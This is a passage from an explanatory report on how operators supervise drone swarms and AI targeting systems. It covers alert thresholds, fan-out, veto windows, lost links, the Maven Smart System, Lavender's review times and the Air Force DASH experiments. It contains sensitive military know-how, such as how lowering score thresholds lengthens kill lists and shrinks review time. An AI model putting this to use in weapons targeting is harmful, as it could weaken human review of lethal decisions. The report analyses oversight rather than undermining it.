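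However, this comparison assumes that the operator checks every alert equally well. Suppose she recognises 95% of the real threats in a list of 28 alerts but only 70% in a list of 209, because she is tired and expects another false alarm. She would then stop 7.6 threats with the high threshold and 6.7 with the middle one, so the high threshold would protect the coast better even though the detector misses more threats at that setting. A designer has to test the threshold with people at the screen, because the detector's own figures don't measure how well operators check alerts.

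A second check can improve the choice itself. If another sensor with the same error rates checks the 209 tracks before the operator sees them, about 13 alerts remain, of which nine are real. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Two cameras may both misclassify the same floating log as a swimmer, whereas radar might not. Cybersyn's waiting period had a similar purpose, with the factory manager as the second check.

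### Displaying progress towards the goal

Alerts warn the operator that something may be wrong, but they don't show whether she will get the outcome she asked for. Cook and Smallman found that organisations tend to keep old displays after the task has changed, partly because people have poor intuitions about which formats are effective. Cook and Smallman therefore interviewed experts about the work and left the choice of display to specialists in human perception.

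*Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a display called Goal Terrain, which would show goals and subgoals, progress towards each, and whether each is still feasible. It would also show alerts in the context of the goals they affect. The paper offers only a concept and an outline of how to test it, so the expected benefits, such as shorter communication between people and machines, have not yet been tested.

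The coastguard officer's goal was for a camera to pass over every point of the shore at least once every fifteen minutes. At 02:00, a progress display could add the following to her map:

| What she needs to know | What the map shows | What the progress display adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome | Twelve drones spread along the shore | 57 of 60 kilometres are on schedule, but no camera has passed the headland for 22 minutes |
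| Constraints close to being broken | Drone 7 is 800 metres from the airport's approach path | On its present course, drone 7 will enter the path in under seven minutes |
| Age of the data | Drone 4 is behind the headland | Drone 4 last reported six minutes ago and could now be seven kilometres away |

The display should show how far the system is from the outcome in the same terms as the order. The officer asked for every point to be covered, so "95% covered" could mislead her, because the missing 5% may be the beach that smugglers prefer. The coverage figure should count only the stretches where a camera could have seen a boat, so that it drops when fog comes in. The display should also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so that she knows whether the planner is already dealing with it.

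For constraints, the time left before a breach is often more useful than the distance. Drone 7 is drifting towards the approach path at two metres per second. Another drone might be closer, only 300 metres away, but need less attention because it is flying parallel to the path. Sorting the list by shortest time left rather than by distance would direct the officer to drone 7 first.

Old data is dangerous when the display doesn't distinguish it from new data. Out-of-date records can lead to deaths, as in the strike on Minab in Iran. The convoy experiment suggests that a timestamp alone may not be enough, so the display should show what the data's age implies. For example, it could draw a circle around drone 4's last position that grows until the next report arrives. A sector with no recent report should turn grey, because leaving it green would imply that nothing is wrong there.

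## How many systems can one operator supervise, and when can that operator still intervene?

One operator can supervise anything from a few machines to about a hundred, depending on how long the machines work well without her and how many of them a single order can move. The trials with the largest numbers used highly automated vehicles, some or all of them simulated. Ukrainian forces reportedly use much smaller swarms in combat. An operator who supervises many machines may not be able to stop each one, because she must notice a problem, understand it and get an order through before the machine acts.

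### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at once without loss of performance. The usual estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine performs well unattended, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to check the machine and give it new instructions.

Suppose a drone can patrol for 120 seconds before it needs attention, and the operator then spends 20 seconds on it. While that drone flies alone, she can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, and she finishes just as the first one needs her again:

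fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

This assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. In practice, a drone may wait because she is busy with another, hasn't noticed the problem, or has to work out what the drone was doing. Mary Cummings's correction adds this waiting time to the interaction time. With 20 seconds of waiting, the estimate falls to 4:

fan-out = 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4

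The correction fits best when the operator spends the waiting time reorienting herself, because she can't use that time for another drone. It is more conservative when a drone is waiting in a queue, because she is doing useful work elsewhere during that time.

In this example, waiting also makes a faster menu less useful than drones that need help less often. Halving the interaction time to 10 seconds would raise the uncorrected estimate from 7 to 13, but the corrected one only from 4 to 5. Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds would raise the corrected estimate to 7.

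Both estimates use averages, so they don't show what happens when several drones need help at the same time. If a gust pushes all seven off course at once, the operator won't get to the last one for two minutes.

### Where the formula fails for swarms

The formula counts a separate interaction for each machine, but one order to a swarm can move many machines. If each 20-second order directs ten drones, the same arithmetic gives seven groups, or 70 drones. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes studies in which workload stayed level as the swarm grew, because people controlled the group instead of its individual members. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) presents a system in which the operator marks regions on a tablet and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. The system's developers expected this to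 free the operator's attention but had not yet tested its effect on workload.

The formula also treats the machines as independent. But members of a swarm block each other's paths, share a radio network and fly in the same wind, so many of them may need help for the same reason at the same time.

The number of machines can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. After an increase of eight, people did worse than they normally did with a swarm of that size, and after a decrease of eight they did better. The task involved only watching, which software could often do instead. But the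 result suggests that a control room operator who suddenly inherits a colleague's drones may perform worse, even if she could normally manage the new total.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme tested swarms in six field exercises at US military training towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies one team at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

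The commander worked in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Small drones and ground robots searched the buildings for printed tags that stood for intelligence, explosives or hostile people. Some tags could disable a robot over Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases. The commander launched each phase and then called tactics, which are much like plays, in response to what the robots found. The commander could have a building searched by selecting it and letting the software choose suitable robots nearby. Each robot planned its own route, and drones with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. When robots blocked each other, the commander could nudge them, stop them or send them back to the launch area.

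Adams and colleagues measured the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these data into a workload score from 0 to 100 and classed any score of 60 or more as overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the normal estimates instead of the total.) The average hides large differences:

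| Period | Estimates in overload | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve shifts | 3.1% | Missions of varying size, some wholly simulated |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 16.2% | The commander launched as many robots as possible for visiting officials |
| 16 November, after the visitors left | 4.7% | The mission continued with 30 simulated robots added |
| 17 November, midday | 6.1% | High winds and repeated network failures |
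| 18 November, afternoon | 0% | Two commanders shared the swarm, and the researchers measured one |

The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds on 17 November, when the network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to only 30 simulated robots. Later in the same shift, the commander directed more than 100 simulated robots with a workload mostly in the normal range. The condition of the system therefore affected workload more than the number of robots did. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams adds that workload rose while a commander adjusted a play but didn't change when the commander launched a finished plan.

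One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose the robots. The team wanted to launch only simulated drones, but the software might have picked real ones near the safety crew. The commander therefore had to select each drone individually and could not use a single order to move many at once.

The study shows that a well-trained person can keep a large, mostly self-managing swarm busy. But it had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system. The 103 robots that one commander deployed on 16 November included simulated ones, and they weren't all active at once. The largest force, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries and monitored safety. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles, in which the commander planned the mission but didn't directly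 command the swarm.

A normal workload is also weak evidence that a commander is in control. The workload may be normal because the robots need little help, or because nobody has noticed that one of them is doing something wrong.

### Ratios in 2025 and 2026

Delivery companies have a commercial reason to assign more drones to each pilot. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the drone company Wing in a simulator. Each pilot supervised a fleet with a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight, then one with a target of 80 to 100. Measured workload stayed in the normal range, and the larger fleet made no reliable difference in routine flight. The drones could handle most events themselves, and the pilots spent most of their effort checking for crewed aircraft.

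The researchers claim that their findings debunk the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That conclusion is too strong for a study that had six participants and Wing as a partner. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty.

Combat makes supervision harder because an enemy can jam the radio links and shoot down the drones. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from The Economist, reports that even the smallest ordinary drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one operator in charge of a scout and two bombers. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers attacked it automatically.

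Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, sends drones to an area where they circle until the operator tells them to strike targets that she has identified. A National Guard operator says it has been very effective at stopping massed Russian assaults, but gives no number of drones per operator. These examples have different kinds of evidence behind them:

| System | Machines per operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
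| Swarmer in Ukraine | 3 | Reported combat use |
| Swarmer's larger swarm | Up to 25 drones, number of operators not given | Company's account of its tests |
| Swarm Forge in the US | 4 | Military demonstration, with the contractor's account of the operator's role |
| Wing delivery drones | 80 to 100 intended | Simulator study with six pilots |
| OFFSET | About 100 | Field exercise with real and simulated robots |

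Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because radio networks that let so many drones share data are hard to build. In March 2026, Russian commentators described attacks by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. But the size of an attack doesn't show how many people controlled it, because each drone could have had its own pilot.

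### Consent, exception and the time to decide

The number of machines an operator can supervise may be much higher than the number whose decisions she can check. If she responds late, a system that waits for her approval (management by consent) may miss an opportunity, while one that acts unless she vetoes the action (management by exception) will go ahead.

Suppose the coastguard officer's drones can drop flares to light up suspicious boats. A flare could start a fire on a boat and can't be taken back. She needs 5 seconds to notice a request, 20 to understand it and 3 to press a button, and the radio takes another 2 seconds to deliver her answer. One decision therefore takes 30 seconds. If several requests arrive together, each further one adds 23 seconds, because she has already noticed the alert but must still judge the case:

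| Requests at once | Last answer arrives after | Under consent | Under exception with a 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | The drone waits 30 seconds | She can veto it |
| 2 | 53 seconds | The second drone waits 53 seconds | She can veto both |
| 3 | 76 seconds | The third drone waits 76 seconds | The third flare drops before a veto can arrive |

With the Patriot's window of about 15 seconds, she would still be trying to understand the first request when the drone acted.

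A steady stream of requests can also exceed her capacity. If 100 drones each make one request every half hour, she receives 200 an hour. At 23 seconds each, she can judge at most 156 an hour, even without a break. Under consent, the other 44 each hour join a growing queue. Under exception, they go ahead without review, even though the interface allows her to veto them.

Operators can't use a veto in time if the veto window is shorter than the time they need to respond. Designers should measure that time with the full number of machines and look at the slow responses as well as the average. If operators take 30 seconds on average but more than 60 in one case out of ten, a 60-second window will be too short for a tenth of their vetoes. Requiring consent can also stop being a meaningful check when requests arrive so fast that the operator can approve them but has no time to consider them. The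 same concern applies to review time per target in targeting centres.

Heffner and Hassaine warn in a 2011 conference paper, *Towards Intelligent Operator Interfaces in Support of Autonomous UVS Operations*, that drone operators who concentrated on text chat tended to miss important cues on their main display. Putting urgent requests and messages in one place could therefore reduce response time by helping operators notice them sooner.

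*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a fighter cockpit display meant to shorten the time a pilot needs to understand a plan. The pilot sees each plan's expected success, its risk and a few coloured icons, and opens the details only if needed. When a new missile battery threatens a mission by eight drones, the screen shows alternative plans side by side. If such a display cut the time the coastguard officer needs to judge a request from 20 seconds to 10, she could veto four simultaneous requests within a minute instead of two. The design still needs an evaluation with fighter pilots.

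Asking the operator for approval less often also helps. A drone can take over from one with a low battery without waiting for approval, because the operator can easily reverse the swap. Using a flare should require her consent, because it can't be undone if she misses the chance to veto it.

### Recall and lost links

A recall order takes effect only when the machine receives it. In the coastguard example, a response takes 30 seconds in all. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time, so an officer who notices a mistake when the drone is 500 metres from the boat is too late. If her screen also lags by 30 seconds, she must start to react while the screen still shows the drone 1,200 metres away. The map could mark this last point for recall, and the software could move the mark outwards as the link slows.

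Delays of that size occurred in OFFSET. One commander estimated that the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date at times and said, "We were flying blind." On 17 November, the team launched its plan at 13:31 without receiving any position data. Older drones soon began to fall, probably because of the wind. The menu included a recall command, but the commander couldn't use it or issue any other orders until the data returned. The commander began trying to recall those drones at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

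Loss of contact can also be routine. The OFFSET robots needed a clear line of sight to the base station and often lost it among the buildings. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what a machine does when it hears nothing:

- **Continue.** This suits a mission beyond radio range, but the machine may pursue a goal that the operator has already cancelled.
- **Hold position.** This gives the operator time to catch up, although the small OFFSET drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.
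- **Return or land.** This ends the task safely if the route and landing place are clear, but leaves a gap in a patrol.

Heffner and Hassaine write that some missions require an aircraft to finish its task even after it permanently loses contact. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed aircraft, could already fly a plan loaded before take-off without further orders. They add that intelligence located only in the control station is little help once the link fails. Safeguards located only there have the same weakness, so each machine must carry its own copy of its forbidden areas and default behaviour.

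An operator who is silent may be content with the plan, busy with another drone or cut off by a failed radio. A machine can detect a dead link if the control station sends it a regular signal, but that signal doesn't show whether anyone is watching. For irreversible actions, the safer default is to treat every silence as a refusal. Pasika's drones do this by circling until the operator orders a strike.

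Recalling one drone from a swarm may not stop the attack on its target. Auterion, the contractor in the Swarm Forge demonstration, says its software automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone. The software might do the same when an operator recalls a drone without cancelling its target. A stop command must therefore apply to the task and reach every machine that could take it over.

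### Taking over after a quiet period

An operator who takes over part of a swarm after an hour of passive watching responds more slowly because she lacks current knowledge of its state, the same problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Before she can choose a safe correction, she must find the affected machine, learn its current task, work out why the plan has failed and check how her order would affect the other machines.

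Very reliable fleets may make the problem worse. In the trials by Adams and colleagues, the six Wing pilots rated their own workload with the larger fleet at an average of 18 out of 100, just inside the range that the researchers class as too little work. Body sensors measured workload in the normal range, and the pilots remained aware of the situation, so the ratings don't show that they had stopped paying attention. But each trial lasted only an hour, and the pilots knew that researchers were watching them, so a night shift in which nothing happens would be a harder test.

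Estimates of takeover time should therefore come from tests that interrupt operators after a long, quiet spell. If the coastguard officer needs 20 seconds to understand a request when she is alert but 50 after three uneventful hours, her total response time rises from 30 seconds to 60. A one-minute veto window would then leave no margin, even for a single request. Where the machines can safely hold position, the software could pause the affected group until she has caught up and agreed to resume.

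## How is a targeting centre run through such an interface?

The US military's main targeting interface, the Maven Smart System, lets staff work on one shared map. Software marks possible targets, an operator selects one and compares ranked ways of striking it, commanders approve the strike, and analysts review the damage on the same screen. People still make the formal decisions. Good evidence shows that this takes fewer staff and less time than older methods, but there is much less evidence on how often the decisions are right. If a 20-person targeting cell worked at the pace the US Army hopes for, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

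### From a yellow box to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch and the Pentagon wanted software to search it. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, is a decision-support system, meaning it proposes or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person.

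CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which show most of what an operator does when a new threat appears. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds the approval stage.

1. The operator opens a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Software searches the images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
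3. The operator selects one of these detections as a target.
4. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and ranks them. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The operator picks an option and requests approval from the chain of command.
6. After approval, the operator sends the order from the same screen.
7. The operator watches the effects through drones or satellites, and analysts record the damage.

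In one demonstration, a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Much of this is integration, since staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. When software takes over the gathering, a commander can use the time saved to check each target for longer, to process more targets, or to run the centre with fewer people.

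The three measures in step 4 compare ways of striking a target. They do not help the operator judge whether it is the right target, although the map can also show where civilians live. That judgement depends on the analyst who confirms the label, the operator who selects the target, and whatever the approving officer checks. The ranking also depends on the weights discussed earlier, because someone has to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to save a given amount of fuel.

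### Which steps remain human

The demonstrations show a target that appears suddenly. In an air campaign, staff prepare many targets in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six steps, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

- A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
- Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that forces must not strike.
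- A weapons specialist matches targets with available munitions.
- A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
- Planners turn the database into a war plan.
- Operations staff write orders for the units.

The commander states the desired outcome in the first step, and later steps turn it into targets. Maven can shorten at least some of this work. US policy still requires people to select all targets, but a person can select a target from a machine's list without looking for alternatives or checking the record behind it.

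Palantir's software could reduce the human role further. Its representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, 2026) that an operator could approve a target and the system would connect the sensor to the weapon. In one example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information on a phone or tablet.

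This is still management by consent, and the aircraft example has two approvals. But if the pilot sees only what the platform sent, the second approval may add little, because both people rely on the same data.

### What language models add

Computer vision finds objects in pictures, while language models let operators question the system in ordinary sentences. CSIS describes several Palantir tools for this. One answers questions about uploaded documents, another provides assistants with access to the organisation's own information, and a third lets users build functions without writing code. A library of disclosure rules helps staff work out what intelligence they may share with allies.

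Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections over time. These answers are harder to check than a yellow box around a detected object. An analyst can compare the box with the picture inside it, but checking a claimed pattern may require going back through a large share of the detections.

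Accounts differ on whether the language model recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude was the model in use when the Iran war began, before a dispute over the company's limits on use led the Pentagon to order its removal. Defense One concludes that Claude was an add-on that helped other parts of Maven work together and did not recommend targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts could be right if Claude passed the request to other software that produced the ranking. Either way, the ranking acts as a recommendation for an operator who works from the top of the list.

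An anonymous official at the geospatial agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Nobody can check either number without knowing what the official timed.

### Who uses it

The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An earlier count, of 20,000 active users in May 2025, is harder to compare because the geospatial agency's director gave it for "NGA Maven", the agency's image-analysis tool, which *AI 'unchained'* (Breaking Defense, 2025) distinguishes from the Maven Smart System.

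Most of these people probably don't choose targets. The Marine Corps had about 5,500 users in one month of 2026, and it also files its situation reports through a Maven application. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has let all its commands, including the reserves, use the system (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Every US combatant command uses Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

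In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Army meanwhile began to develop an eight-hour practical course for operators, which Stenson (2026) describes in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Eight hours may be enough to learn the menus, but operators would probably need longer to learn when the detector tends to be wrong.

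NATO's version of Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and may now be used for exercises and real missions on classified networks. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO keeps the data on its own servers and that the platform supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral AI. Ukraine uses Maven to help intercept Russian attack drones, and Poland's defence ministry plans to buy it (Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*).

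### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Participants find possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The series starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider that cell the most efficient in US military history.

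The hundredfold saving in staff is too large to dismiss, but it can't all be attributed to Maven, because satellites and networks also improved in the intervening twenty years. The exercise also had nobody trying to deceive the sensors or destroy the headquarters. The count of 20 leaves out the people who build and maintain the software, work that involved at least 21 companies. Most importantly, matching the older cell's output doesn't show that the new cell made as few mistakes.

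In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, which fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are now out of date, since Maven's developers worked with the corps in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revision, and at that pace the software would have gone through about ten more cycles by late 2026. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and the developers improved it. That is encouraging, but the fix depended on soldiers looking closely enough to notice the problem. A new detector may still lose accuracy in conditions that its developers haven't tested.

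### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, provided evidence from combat. The table combines figures from CSIS, Terrill and Harper with daily averages calculated from them.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | About 500 |
| First 38 days | About 13,000 | About 340 |

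CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Preparation seems to explain part of the increase, since the daily average fell to a little over 300 after the first day and stayed near that level. The opening strikes could draw on lists that staff had built in peacetime, while later ones depended more on finding new targets, reviewing damage and having enough aircraft and munitions. Maven probably helped with all of this, but the counts don't show how much it contributed compared with the other factors.

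The number of targets struck is also a proxy for what the campaign was meant to achieve. Joshi credits the US military with "operational excellence" but sees no mechanism connecting the targets with the aims of the war. The count doesn't measure accuracy either. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, including a school in Minab.

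Official claims about speed vary even within a single document. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, he wrote that the time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The geospatial agency's director said that, in an exercise, one cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

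These claims are compatible if they refer to different tasks. Software can search a database or propose a weapon in seconds, but intelligence staff, lawyers, planners and pilots take hours to agree on a day's strikes, and most of that time is human work. It is dangerous to expect the whole process to take seconds, because that would require leaving out most of the review.

### Seventy-two seconds

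Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. They have not said that a cell of 20 people, the size of the one in Scarlet Dragon, should meet this goal. If it did, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

That is the most generous estimate, because it assumes that everyone reviews targets without a break and that one person handles each case. Other divisions of the work leave less:

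| Who reviews the 1,000 decisions | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| All 20 people, with one on each case | 72 seconds |
| All 20 people, with two on each case | 36 seconds |
| Five people, while the other 15 do other work | 18 seconds |
| One commander who approves everything | 3.6 seconds |

A cell with a short average review time may still examine the difficult cases carefully. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are obvious mistakes, such as farm vehicles that the software took for missile launchers, and the cell dismisses each in 10 seconds. That uses 8,000 seconds and leaves 320 seconds, more than five minutes, for each of the other 200, so an analyst could look at a recent image, compare it with an older one and check the list of protected sites. This works only if the quick decisions are the dismissals. If the cell approves obvious-looking targets in 10 seconds, it will miss cases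 where an old record makes a civilian building look obviously military.

Even the first day of the Iran war was far slower than this. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, which would give a 20-person cell nearly 29 minutes for each. Many more than 20 people worked on the campaign, although they also had to consider targets that nobody struck. The Army's goal is about 24 times that day's strike rate, and review time would shrink accordingly unless the Army added people.

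### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known dispute over review time concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly helped select and prioritise buildings and infrastructure. Lavender reportedly produced a database of people that at one point contained 37,000 potential targets, most of them thought to be junior militants. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, an analyst decided whether each case qualified as a target, and a higher-level intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

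+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported on the Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024, relying largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the second report, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Officers chose the threshold above which a person became a potential target. Sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

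The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The same software could fit both descriptions, depending on what analysts did with the score and how long they took. An audit log with the time of each approval would help determine which is accurate. In March 2026, Defense One judged that target production had outpaced verification even more in the Israeli military than in the American one, but it gave no figures.

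If the 20-second figure is right, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes a name, the same list would take 20 people nearly 39 shifts each. A military that wants to act on such a list quickly must assign many reviewers, shorten the list or accept superficial reviews.

The length of the list depends on the threshold. Suppose that software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and that one team has 120,000 seconds (about 33 hours) to review the names. All of these numbers are invented:

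| Threshold | Names on the list | Fighters | Other people | Review time per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 120 seconds |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 60 seconds |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 30 seconds |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list by adding 2,000 names, but only 400 of them belong to fighters. An officer who looks only at the length of the list would not see that the other 1,600 are errors, or that reviewers now have half as long to check each name.

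As with the radar alerts, whoever chooses the threshold trades missed targets against false ones. This choice is a way of setting the outcome, although it may look like a technical setting on the screen. A headquarters that demands more targets each day can get them by lowering the threshold, without anyone ordering a less careful campaign. The definition of a fighter also affects the number of targets. If police officers or relatives of militants are labelled as fighters in the training data, the list will be longer at every threshold. Both choices therefore need a commander's approval and an entry in the audit log, as an order would.

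### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested decision support more openly than most armed forces. Its DASH experiments, which began in April 2025, gave software teams about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. A follow-up called MASH combined the tools in May 2026. The official results look like this:

| Experiment | Task | Claim about speed | Claim about quality |
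|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Match a weapon to a target | Under ten seconds, with 30 times more options | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3 | Plan a whole course of action | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |
| MASH | All three tasks | Five or six taskings in the time of one | Options "accurate", in one operator's words |

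The tasks differ between experiments, so the rows don't show a trend. In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools before doing similar ones with the new software (Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*), so some of the sevenfold gain may have come from practice.

Henley's press release on DASH 2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy on par with that of people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters days later that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Both statements can be true if people's plans were also often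 unworkable, which the later figure of 48% for people in DASH 3 makes plausible.

The speed figures for DASH 2 also depend on whether one compares time per batch or plans per second. Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software therefore finished its batch 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans per second and reported a factor of 400. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to find the plans that won't work.

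Looking through the options could take an operator considerable time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, she would need 50 minutes to look through the options for one problem. In one case described in the press release, 70% of recommendations were valid, before an adjustment that would have raised the share above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid. In practice she would read only the first few, so the software's ranking matters more than the number of solutions.

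DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most impressive comparison. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and fewer than half of these were workable. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that the tools were up to 90% faster and could generate plans in under a minute. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% would still leave nearly two minutes, so his two claims may refer to different tools or problems.

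Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the best software retained all of it while people forgot parts. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned up the data and rewritten the documents so that its software could use them. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

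The 97% is also the result for the best tool only, and comparing the best machine with the typical person favours the machine. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that Claude described after DASH 2.

For MASH, the Air Force Research Laboratory built an orchestrator that let different companies' tools exchange data behind one interface. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. This is one person's account, and his team had practised for a week while programmers sitting behind them fixed problems. But it describes people and software working together, which is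 closer to how a targeting centre operates than a contest between them.

At that rate, each tasking takes about ten minutes. A team could instead handle two an hour and spend the other 40 minutes checking them, which would still double its output.

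## How do control panels for automated influence campaigns work?

The operator of an automated influence campaign chooses an audience, a message and a set of fake accounts, and software writes or distributes much of the content. The control panel then counts things like posts, followers and reactions. The operator usually wants to change beliefs or votes, which the panel can't measure. Leaked documents, a government advisory and undercover reporting show fairly well what these panels let people do. There is much less evidence that the campaigns change many minds, even though controlled studies have found AI to be very persuasive.

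### Naming an audience and a belief

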